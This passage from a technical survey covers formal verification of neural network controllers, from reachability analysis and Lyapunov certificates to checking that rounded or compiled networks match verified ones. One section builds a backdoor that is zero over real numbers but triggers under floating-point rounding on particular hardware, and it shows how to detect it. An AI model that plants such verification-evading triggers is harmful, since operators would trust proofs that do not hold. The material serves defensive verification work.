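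*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier that won the 2025 competition, keeps this dependence by treating the plant and the network as one graph of operations. The verifier has linear bounds for many operations that occur in equations of motion, including sines, products and divisions. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at least as large as both 0 and x + y − 1, and no larger than x or y. Applying the bounds to one step after another gives a reachable set for each step.

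A linear formula leaves some error when the equations are curved or many ReLUs are unstable. A Taylor model, a common way to describe reachable sets, therefore adds an error interval to a polynomial in the starting state. This interval can grow too. Suppose the cart's formula after one step is 0.225 + 0.075z, with an error of up to 0.01 either way. If the tool passes the error through the plant and the network separately, the error bound grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 at every step and reaches about 17 after ten more steps.

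Shrink wrapping limits this growth by moving the error into the formula. In the example, 0.225 + 0.085z covers the same range without a separate error. If the next step is exact, the result is 0.0675 + 0.0255z, or 0.042 to 0.093, while keeping the error separate would have given 0.024 to 0.111. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, use this technique whenever the error becomes large. Their controllers choose each action by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function instead of using a neural network, and the tool has to follow those steps as well. For a pole balanced on a cart, the numerator of one gradient formula has more than 31,000 terms.

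Tools can also split the starting set. Cutting the cart's range at 0.75 and bounding each half separately gives a next state between −0.075 and 0.525 overall, instead of between −0.3 and 0.75. But halving the range of every state variable gives 2ⁿ pieces for n variables, or 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12, so tools split only some variables. Li and colleagues prefer to split the variable with the largest product of its range and its coefficient in the linear bound.

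*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that combines these methods, using Taylor models for the plant and linear bounds for the network. Earlier tools also combined them, but they discarded the dependence by converting the Taylor model to plain intervals before passing it to the network. DiffReach keeps the dependence as a formula throughout and runs on a graphics processor. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70% and increased the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

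Shen and Chou also compared DiffReach with a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps together. On a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and a horizon of ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster and its sets were only slightly larger.

For larger systems, they compared the computed sets with the spread of 100,000 simulated runs.

| System | State variables | Run time | Size relative to the simulated spread |
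|---|---|---|---|
| Six quadrotors coupled as if by springs | 72 | 0.20 s | 1.37 times as wide in position, on average |
| Arm with ten joints, no splitting | 40 | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide at the tip |
| Arm with ten joints, 512 pieces | 40 | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 times as wide at the tip |

Each analysis covered 100 steps, or two seconds of flight for the quadrotors and one second of movement for the arm. Simulated runs rarely reach the true extremes, so the real excess is probably smaller than the table's figures. These tests show how the method scales with the number of state variables, not with the size of the network.

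Long runs are still difficult to verify. When Shen and Chou analysed a neural controller for a quadrotor over five times the usual horizon, 42% of the computed reachable sets grew without limit. Splitting on the three angles that describe the quadrotor's attitude reduced this to 24%. Among the sets that stayed bounded, it reduced the median volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times the simulated volume. Training with a penalty for large reachable sets produced controllers with much tighter sets but slightly less accurate tracking.

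Another remedy is to cut a long task into short ones. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car that senses the track walls with 1,081 laser rays. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. For each kind, they trained a separate network and chose an entry region and an exit region. The verifier had to prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without hitting a wall. Every exit region also had to lead safely into the entry region of every possible next segment.

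Together, these proofs cover any track made from the five kinds of segment, however long. The error no longer accumulates, because the analysis restarts from a known region at each segment. Another network predicts which segment the car is in, but it can misclassify a distant sharp turn as a straight. The proof therefore has to cover runs in which the car uses the wrong controller for a while.

Controllers with memory add another difficulty, because a recurrent network's action depends on an internal state that summarises what it has observed so far. Marzari and colleagues explain that an over-approximation of these internal states may include some that no real history can produce, which leads to false alarms. They also describe the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem. Without such benchmarks, it is hard to compare run times from different papers.

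### Certificates for unlimited time

A forward analysis covers a fixed number of steps unless the computed set returns to a region the analysis has already examined. For the cart, this happens after one step if the starting set is the whole track, since the next state always lies between −0.2 and 0.3.

Many requirements have no time limit. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must keep visiting two offices forever and must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. A finite run can show that the robot broke the second rule, but no finite run can show that it will always follow either one. A certificate is a function of the state that reduces such a requirement to a condition on a single step. Proving that the condition holds in every relevant state proves that the requirement holds for all time.

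A Lyapunov function certifies stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. It works like a measure of energy that the controller keeps draining away. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a function V and a number κ greater than zero:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), so V loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step.

These conditions have to hold throughout a region that the system never leaves. For the cart, we can use V = x². On the right half of the track, x′ = 0.3x, so V(x′) = 0.09x². On the left half, x′ = 0.2x, so V(x′) = 0.04x². In both cases V falls by at least 91%, so the second condition holds with κ = 0.91. V therefore tends to zero, and the cart settles at the centre from any start on the track.

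A verifier has to prove this with bounds. On the range from 0.5 to 1, the next state x′ is at most 0.3, so V(x′) is at most 0.09. V(x) is at least 0.25, so V falls by at least 0.16. With the looser bounds from before, x′ could be as high as 0.75 and V(x′) as high as 0.5625. Those bounds would allow V to rise by as much as 0.3125, and the verifier would have to split the range.

Splitting doesn't help at the target, because on any range that includes zero, however small, V(x) can be zero while the upper bound on V(x′) is positive. Tools deal with this by allowing a tiny tolerance or leaving out a small region around the target. If the tool leaves out positions within 0.01 of the centre, four ranges on each side are enough for the proof. But the proof then shows only that the cart gets within 0.01 of the centre.

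With more than one state variable, the shape of the region causes a further problem. Suppose V = x² + y². The region that the system never leaves is then a disc, {V < ρ}, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. The condition may fail in the corners of a square around the disc, where it doesn't matter. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove, for every state in the square, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in the square.

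States outside the disc satisfy the first part automatically. From a state inside the disc, V falls and the next state is in the square, so that state is also in the disc. Every start in the disc therefore leads to the target, which proves that the disc is part of the system's region of attraction, the set of all starts from which the system reaches its target.

The same idea can cover disturbances. If something pushes the cart by up to 0.1 at every step, the earlier calculation for a bounded control error applies with V = |x|. Once the cart is within 0.1/0.7 (about 0.143) of the centre, it stays within that distance.

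A barrier function certifies safety instead of stability. It is a function h that is zero or positive in exactly the states that the designer counts as safe. In continuous time, h may fall at a rate of at most αh, for some positive number α, so it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from ten metres away but only 0.5 m/s from one metre away, so it never hits the wall.

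For the cart, h = 1 − x² works as a barrier function. It is the polynomial E from the earlier proof for u = −0.95x with the sign reversed, and it also never decreases when the network steers the cart. The rule u = −0.2x keeps the cart at its starting position, so h doesn't change, and the rule passes the barrier test but fails the Lyapunov test. A barrier function therefore cannot show that a controller performs its task.

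A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action keeps h from falling too fast. Meeting this condition proves that a shield would always have a safe action available, but the network may output a different action. To verify the network itself, the condition must use the action the network outputs.

### Training a certificate with the controller

For most plants, nobody can write V or h by hand, so engineers often represent the certificate as a second neural network and train it together with the controller. Training doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, so a verifier then checks the finished pair. The result of this check doesn't depend on how the certificate was found. α,β-CROWN also accepts queries written for dReal, an SMT solver for real arithmetic, so a team can check the same condition with both programs to guard against bugs.

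One method trains both networks on sampled states, searches for states that violate the condition, adds them to the data and trains again. Li and colleagues note that the method usually needs a carefully designed starting point, and that the resulting networks can be difficult to verify even if they have no counterexamples.

Certified training instead includes the verifier's bounds in the quantity it minimises. For the cart's range from 0.5 to 1, the penalty is zero if the verifier can show that V falls by at least 0.16. If its bounds allow V to rise by 0.3125, the penalty is 0.3125, even though the real V never rises. The bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so the training program can compute how to change the weights to reduce the penalty. The program also splits ranges on which the penalty stays positive. Training thus favours networks for which the verifier's bounds are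 tight. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Certificates avoid the growth of error over time, but the verifier has to check the condition everywhere in the region, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the certificate is itself a network, the query includes its neurons as well as the controller's and, in continuous time, the certificate's gradient. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. If no certificate passes, the controller may still be safe, since a different function might have worked.

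### What no algorithm can decide

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proved that no program can take any network and any plant and always answer correctly whether the loop will ever reach a given set of states. The problem is undecidable even if the network uses only ReLUs, the plant is piecewise linear, there is a single starting state and nothing is random.

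The proof makes the closed loop imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will eventually halt. Akintunde and colleagues store the tape to the left and right of the machine's head as two real numbers. For example, the symbols 1, 0, 2 could become the decimal 0.102. To read the first symbol, the system multiplies by ten, which gives 1.02, and subtracts the 1. Each step of the machine needs only piecewise-linear operations like these, which a ReLU network can carry out. The loop reaches a state marked "halted" if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches that state could also decide whether any Turing machine halts.

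The theorem rules out a single method that works in every case, but a particular controller may still have a proof, and the cart's took a few lines. A sound tool can also prove many systems safe if it is allowed to sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. Bak and Tran's backward search could in principle run forever by following an endless chain of earlier states that never reaches a permitted start, although they never saw this happen.

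The theorem also doesn't apply when the number of steps is fixed. Akintunde and colleagues show that an algorithm can always settle questions about k steps by writing k copies of the network and the plant into a mixed-integer linear program. For the cart, ten steps need 20 ReLUs. Their method also handles plants that can respond to an action in several ways, such as an intruder with a choice of manoeuvres. With three possible responses at each step, there are 243 paths after five steps and 59,049 after ten. The method can check these paths in parallel and stop at the first violation, so it is well suited to finding failures that occur early in a run.

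In the worst case, even this bounded problem is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. For a real controller, running out of time is therefore a more common obstacle than undecidability. The Turing machine construction also needs numbers with unlimited precision, which a controller's processor doesn't have because it stores each number in 32 or 64 bits.

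## Checking that the deployed version matches the verified network

The proofs so far concern the network as the training program stored it, but the network that controls the machine is often different. Engineers round the weights to fewer bits to fit a small processor, and they may remove some weights. A compiler then converts the result to machine code or a circuit, and the hardware orders and rounds the arithmetic in its own way. Any of these steps can change the controller's commands. A chip team faces the same situation after synthesis. The verified network corresponds to the team's register-transfer description, so equivalence checking applies almost unchanged.

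Compiling should not change the network's function, so strict equality is the natural requirement. Rounding the weights changes the function on purpose, so the team needs ε-equivalence and some margin in the original proof. Suppose an engineer stores the cart controller's weights as multiples of 1/8, which rounds 0.9 to 0.875. If the rounded network's command never differs from the trained one's by more than 0.025, a proof that the trained network keeps the next state at or below 0.3 also shows that the rounded one keeps it at or below 0.325. A proof without margin does not carry over. Left of the centre, for example, the trained network pushes exactly as hard as the hand-written envelope allows, so any upward rounding would take it outside the envelope.

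### Bounding the difference directly

An ordinary verifier can bound each network's output separately and subtract the results. For x between 0.5 and 1, the trained network outputs commands between −0.9 and −0.45, and the rounded one between −0.875 and −0.4375. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −0.4625 and 0.425. As with the earlier interval bounds, this range is far too wide because each end combines the two networks' outputs at different positions.

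Differential verification bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs directly. Here both networks multiply the same x, so the difference is −0.9x + 0.875x = −0.025x, which lies between −0.025 and −0.0125, a range 71 times narrower than the one obtained by bounding each network separately.

In a deeper network, the program carries the difference from layer to layer. Let a be a value entering a layer of the trained network, b the matching value in the rounded network, and d = a − b. If the layer multiplies a by w and b by w′, the new difference is

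wa − w′b = wd + (w − w′)b.

The term wd is the difference from the earlier layers multiplied by this layer's weight, and (w − w′)b is the difference added by rounding that weight. Suppose the cart's network had one more layer, which multiplied the command by 1.9, and rounding changed that weight to 1.875. The first term is between −0.0475 and −0.0238. The second is 0.025 times the rounded command, which is between −0.0219 and −0.0109. Their sum is between −0.0694 and −0.0347, which is the exact range.

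For a ReLU, the rule depends on the signs of its two inputs, a and b. If both are positive, their difference d passes through unchanged, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. If the program cannot determine the signs, the new difference still lies between 0 and d, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them. On the whole track, both of the cart's ReLUs are unstable, but they receive the same inputs in both networks, so d is zero before and after them. Only the output weight differs, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in commands lies between −0.025 and 0. The program gets this result without splitting the track. Computing interval bounds for each network separately would only show that the difference lies between −1.9 and 1.875.

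### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this method in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff and improved it that year with NeuroDiff. Both tools bound each difference from below and above with linear formulas in the network's inputs. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, uses zonotopes instead. In a zonotope, every quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, as in the formula x = 0.75 + 0.25z from the analysis of reachable sets. With that formula, the trained command is −0.675 − 0.225z and the rounded command is −0.65625 − 0.21875z, so the difference is −0.01875 − 0.00625z.

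VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. Each of the two matching ReLUs can be always on, always off or unstable, which gives nine combinations. In six of them, the difference follows from the existing zonotopes. In the other three, where both ReLUs are unstable or one is unstable and the other always on, VeryDiff approximates the difference and adds a variable to cover the error. If the final bound is too loose, it halves the input box and tries again. Because it splits only the inputs, not individual neurons, it is not guaranteed to settle every query.

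Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on the ACAS Xu networks and on networks that recognise handwritten digits. In each pair, the second network was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. They compared VeryDiff with two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and with two older equivalence checkers, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv. NNEquiv passes sets of inputs through one network and then the other, and MILPEquiv writes both networks into a single mixed-integer program.

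| Networks | Tool | Pairs proved ε-equivalent | Counterexamples | Median speed-up of VeryDiff on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| ACAS Xu | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| ACAS Xu | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
| Digits | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 (probably inflated) |
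| Digits | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| Digits | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13 |

On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining bounds on single neurons, so a different configuration might have narrowed its speed gap with VeryDiff. It was better than VeryDiff at finding counterexamples on these networks, probably because it attacks the networks directly before trying to prove anything. Most of VeryDiff's gain comes from tracking the difference between the two networks. It proved about 15 times as many digit queries with the third zonotope, which tracks that difference, as without it. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit queries to NeuroDiff's 410. One pair of networks can appear in several queries.

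For controllers that pick the top-ranked action from a list, tracking the difference between the two networks' outputs only slowed VeryDiff down. A bound on how much the scores differ cannot rule out a change of action when the top two scores are close. Tracking the difference does help with the δ-top-1 equivalence introduced earlier, which requires agreement only where the trained network is confident and the gap between the top scores is therefore large. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 325 on the queries both solved.

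Two tools from 2026 apply the same idea to global robustness, the problem of one network given two slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on VeryDiff's code. It handles networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The best earlier method for this property had reached 15 ReLUs.

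The other tool, SABRE, adds branch and bound. Fukuda and colleagues split on whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative, whereas earlier tools split on whether a single neuron is on or off. Suppose the difference d before a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The straight lines that enclose the difference after the ReLU then allow values up to 0.05 either way at d = 0, although the true value there is 0. When the program treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, the enclosure becomes "between 0 and d", which removes the excess. On 817 problems, including some for ACAS Xu and for images of traffic signs, SABRE solved more and took less time than methods that split on single neurons. It is still incomplete, since a ReLU can remain unstable after the split. The splitting rule does not require the two runs to use the same weights, so it could probably help to compare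 a trained network with its rounded copy, but Fukuda and colleagues did not test that.

### When the two networks differ in structure

Differential verification has to pair each neuron with a counterpart in the other network. VeryDiff can pad a narrower layer with zeros, which is enough for a network with some neurons pruned, but it requires both networks to have the same number of layers. If an engineer replaces a six-layer network with a three-layer one trained to imitate it, the two have no paired neurons to subtract before the outputs.

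Reordering neurons can make the method fail, even when it doesn't change the function. Suppose a compiler swaps the cart's two hidden neurons along with their weights. A program that pairs neurons by position then subtracts ReLU(−x) from ReLU(x), and that difference ranges from −1 to 1. Large changes to the weights also weaken the method. So do many unstable ReLUs in a row, because each one loosens the bound on the difference.

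NNEquiv and MILPEquiv can compare networks with different structures, but they cannot handle networks as large. Teuber and colleagues, who introduced NNEquiv in a 2021 paper, report that MILPEquiv worked well on small cases, such as a pair of digit recognisers with 84 ReLUs in total. NNEquiv divides the inputs into regions where the first network is linear, then subdivides each region until the second is linear too. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the total number of ReLUs in the two networks.

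NNEquiv works poorly on networks that are almost the same. If a neuron switches on at x = 0.9 in the trained network and at x = 0.875 in the rounded one, the program has to examine the region between the two points separately. With 16-bit weights, these regions become so thin that the linear solver's rounding errors can lead to wrong results. Teuber and colleagues therefore use exact fractions to check that a region is empty before discarding it, and they recommend ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for rounded weights.

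### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

All these tools treat a network as a function on real numbers. The order of addition doesn't affect a sum of real numbers, but a processor rounds after each addition, so its result can depend on the order. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 comes out as 1. A neuron may add hundreds of numbers, in an order that depends on the compiler, the numerical library and the hardware. On parallel hardware, the order may change from run to run.

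Careful verifiers allow for rounding only in their own calculations. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between the bounds. If the verifier computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 1. The deployed program may instead compute (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ and output 0, which is outside the bounds.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain what the deployed program computes. They prove that a verifier can correctly bound the real-valued result and still lack this property, even for a sum of constants. They also built networks with a hidden part that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the output accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed output of these networks.

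The cart's network can hide the same trick. Let an attacker add to its command the term

t = 1 − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³).

Over the real numbers, t is 0, so every proof about the original network still holds. But a double-precision program that works from left to right gets t = 1. At x = 0.5, the controller then outputs 0.55 instead of −0.45, and the cart moves to 1.15, off the track. This backdoor is triggered by running the network on a particular computer, rather than by a secret input like the kind described earlier, so the team could test the network thoroughly on its own machines without seeing the fault.

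A number like 2⁵³ would stand out in a small network, and the team can detect it without inspection by using a standard result from numerical analysis. The rounding error of a sum of m terms, added in any order, is at most about (m − 1)·u·S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. This bound is about 4 for the tampered sum, which is a clear warning. For the untampered network, the error in the command is around one ten-millionth even in single precision, which any reasonable margin covers. The bound becomes looser in deep networks, because each layer can amplify the errors of the one before, and it holds only if no step uses a lower precision than the team assumed. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness, and they know of no verifier that achieves it when the order varies at random.

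The deployed program can also remove the uncertainty by always adding in one documented order and precision. A verifier that follows the same order and rounds outwards at each step will then compute bounds that contain the program's output. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another solution. It stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as eighths, so the order of addition doesn't change the total.

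### Fixed-point numbers can overflow

Whole numbers in a processor have a limited range. Four bits can hold sixteen values, which run from −8 to 7 in the usual format for signed numbers. If the cart's controller counts in eighths, it can represent commands from −1 to 0.875. At the left end of the track, the network should command +1, or eight eighths, but the four-bit pattern for 8 is also the pattern for −8. The motor therefore receives −1, and the cart jumps from position −1 to −2.2. This error in the command is far larger than the network's rounding error, which was never more than a few hundredths. A verifier finds the failure only if its query describes the four-bit arithmetic, including what happens when a value exceeds the range.

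Engineers often estimate the ranges a network needs by running it on sample inputs, but other inputs can exceed those ranges. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, which studies a related conversion that lets a server run a network on encrypted data without seeing the data. A widely used encryption scheme permits only additions, multiplications and rotations of a list of numbers, so the conversion replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. Outside that range the polynomial grows without bound, and a single neuron that leaves its range can ruin the output. The researchers searched for inputs that would cause this in an image classifier whose ranges came from samples. By making small changes to ordinary images, they corrupted the output for up to 47% of them.

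They then used differential verification to compute ranges that no permitted input can exceed, and to prove a bound on the difference between the outputs of the original network and its polynomial version. Their method therefore covers a change to the activation functions, which VeryDiff's rules for matching ReLUs do not. Using a separate polynomial for each neuron instead of one per layer reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7. The encryption also adds a little random noise, which has to be bounded separately.

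### Verifiers that write down their proofs

Rounding can cause errors in the verifier as well as the controller, since most verifiers also compute in floating point. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack in which Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver to make it return a wrong result. SAT solvers guard against such errors with the replayable proof logs described earlier.

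Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree of cases. For each case, it lists multipliers for the linear constraints that hold there, and the weighted constraints must add up to a contradiction. For example, one query is whether the cart's next state s can exceed 0.4. On the right half of the track, s = 0.3x and x ≤ 1, so multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.3 gives s ≤ 0.3. On the left half, s = 0.2x and x ≤ 0, so multiplying x ≤ 0 by 0.2 gives s ≤ 0. Both results contradict s > 0.4. The proof consists of the split at x = 0 and the multipliers 0.3 and 0.2, and a short program can check it with exact fractions. A checked proof could replace the Marabou result that had to be assumed as an axiom in Rocq in the antibiotic example.

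A proof like this protects against bugs in the verifier, but it still applies only to real-number arithmetic. For the tampered cart network, the checker would correctly confirm that t is 0, but the cart would still leave the track.

### Controllers trained as integers or as circuits

Another way to close the gap is to train the controller in the form in which it will run. In quantisation-aware training, the network computes with rounded weights and activations while it learns, so it doesn't need to be rounded afterwards. Kresse and Lampert showed that controllers for simulated robots can learn with only 2 or 3 bits per weight and activation.

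*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes a controller that has no weights when deployed. The controller first compares each sensor reading with a list of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the reading has reached and a 0 for each of the others. With thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a cart position of 0.3 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. These bits pass through layers of small lookup tables. Each table takes six bits, which select one of its 64 stored bits as the output. For each action, the controller counts the 1s in a group of final outputs and looks up the command for that count.

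For the cart, counting the three bits directly would be enough. Let the command be 0.75 minus 0.5 for every 1.

| Position | Bits | Command | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.15 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.35 to 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.75 | −0.15 to 0.45 |

Four short calculations prove that the cart stays on the track from any position. They don't have to approximate any ReLUs, because the controller is exactly a Boolean circuit. This also means a chip-design tool can combine the trained tables and the finished netlist into a miter, a circuit that compares their outputs, and check that the outputs are identical for every input. The check must also cover the conversion from sensor readings to bits, because a misplaced threshold would change the commands.

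Training such a circuit is awkward because a table's output jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The training program instead estimates one from how the output would change at the table's other addresses. It also learns which bits each table should read. Only the controller has to be a circuit, so the auxiliary networks that score its actions during training can stay in floating point because they are not deployed.

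Kresse and Lampert trained controllers for five simulated robots and compared them with floating-point networks and with their own earlier 2- and 3-bit networks. The new controllers had two layers of 1,024 tables and 63 thresholds per sensor reading. The scores are medians over ten trained controllers, and the energy figures are estimates for a small FPGA.

| Robot | Score: floating-point | Score: 2–3 bits | Score: circuit | Energy per action: 2–3 bits | Energy per action: circuit |
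|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 | 890 nJ | 2.3 nJ |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 | 80,000 nJ | 2.1 nJ |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 65 nJ | 2.3 nJ |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 5,100 nJ | 2.2 nJ |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 | 28,000 nJ | 2.1 nJ |

The circuits chose an action in two or three clock cycles, or 20 to 30 nanoseconds. The 2- and 3-bit networks needed between 0.21 and 243 microseconds. These figures exclude the time to convert the sensor readings. The circuit figures also exclude the final lookup, which would add about one cycle. Few robots need a new command every 30 nanoseconds, so there would be time to check the safety of each action.

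The circuit did clearly worse only on HalfCheetah, where it learned to run, but more slowly. A much larger version, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds, scored above 10,300, about as high as the 2- and 3-bit network. At that size, learning the connections between the layers would have taken 1.6 billion parameters, so Kresse and Lampert fixed them at random.

Anyone can also use the list of connections to establish that certain sensor readings cannot affect the commands, because the circuit has no connections to them. On average, the Humanoid circuits were connected to only 275 of the 376 readings.

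Training takes more computation than running the circuit, and for now it is feasible only in simulation. A high score also does not prove that a circuit is safe. The cart's circuit had four cases to check, but 63 thresholds on each of ten sensor readings give 64¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, so a verifier must limit its checks to those the plant can reach. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) do this with closed-loop reachability analysis in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They split each set of states along the thresholds, so every piece has one exact action and only the plant's equations need approximation. They use the results to repair unsafe circuits for adaptive cruise control, docking and driving.

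### Two implementations of a large model

Large models also run in several versions. Developers often take a reference implementation from Hugging Face's Transformers library and serve the model to users with vLLM, a program optimised for speed. The two are supposed to compute the same function from the same weights. A mistake in either one usually produces wrong numbers without causing a crash. For example, vLLM has produced wrong outputs because it incorrectly split a combined table of weights.

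*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* presents a tool called Emerge that automatically finds the rewrite rules mentioned earlier. It records the operations of both implementations as graphs and runs both on the same input. Wherever two intermediate results agree to within about 1%, it marks the operations that produced them as possibly equivalent. For example, one implementation of the language model GPT-2 stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped relative to the other, and the two call different functions to multiply by it. Emerge detects that the matrices match after the swap and generates a candidate rule relating the two functions. If the rule passes a check, Emerge merges the two operations and moves on to those that depend on them. It can reuse the rule in every later layer, which saves a lot of work because large models repeat the same few blocks.

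The result in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* rests partly on proof and partly on testing. For simple operations, such as two ways of cutting a table into three equal parts, Emerge uses an SMT solver to prove the rule for all tables of a suitable shape. But vLLM computes attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, in a single piece of optimised code that a solver cannot analyse. Emerge tests rules about such code on random inputs, so it could miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs. The paper also defines equivalence in terms of the mathematical function, so two implementations can pass and still round differently.

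The tool detected 10 of 13 known implementation bugs and found 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. When the outputs don't match, it also points to the earliest operations that best explain the mismatch.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation authorities treat the trained network and the deployed one as separate objects. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the deployed version the "inference model" and asks applicants to verify that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the properties established for the trained model. Applicants also have to assess how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect the results. These differences can include the order and precision of the arithmetic.

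SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in early 2025. EASA's paper does not prescribe a method of proof. An applicant could offer a proof of strict equality for a controller trained as a circuit. For a rounded network, the applicant would have to combine a bound on the difference, a bound on the rounding error and a safety proof with enough margin to cover both.

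## What to do when a check fails

A verifier that cannot prove a property returns either a counterexample or "unknown". The controller may be at fault, but the verifier's bounds may also be too loose, the requirement may be stricter than intended, or the solver may have run out of time or memory. Retraining the network will not fix a badly written requirement, so a team should find the cause before changing anything.

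### Finding the cause

The team starts by replaying the counterexample. It runs the original controller and plant from the counterexample's starting state, without the verifier's approximations.

If the replay also violates the requirement, the next step is to run a trusted controller from the same start. In the cruise-control example, no controller can avoid a crash from a gap of 9 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, so if that start is permitted, the mistake is in the set of permitted starting states. If the trusted controller succeeds, the fault is probably in the network. Somebody should still look at the run, because a network can drive well and still break an overly strict rule.

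If the replay is clean, the alarm may be false, or the replay may have missed a real failure, because verifiers often return a whole region of states and a failure may start from only a few of them. *VESPA* reports a test in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley within 200 steps. The verifier had failed to prove 2,737 small starting regions, and 98.6% of them contained a simulated run that missed the goal. In another test, where a cart balances a pole, one decision tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A thousand replays would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding one of those.

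When a check reports a violation, splitting the region of starting states and verifying each piece separately tests whether loose bounds caused it. On the pole task, the starting states behind each reported violation were split into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed at the step where the whole region had failed, so the violation reported at that step was a false alarm.

A check that times out or runs out of memory gives no evidence either way about the controller. The team can try a smaller region or fewer steps, and run a falsifier in the meantime.

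### Retraining on counterexamples

If the fault is real, the obvious remedy is to add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network. This needs no new tools, and the network may learn a better strategy. Teuber and colleagues repaired most of their cruise-control network this way.

Retraining to fix one failure can change the controller's behaviour elsewhere, because the same weights determine the action in many states. Suppose the cart must never be to the right of 0.25 after one step, but the network takes it from 1 to 0.3. Retraining could fix this by adding −0.05 to every command, which lowers the 0.3 to 0.25. But the cart, which used to settle at the centre, would now settle at −0.0625. The team therefore has to repeat every check after retraining, including those that passed before.

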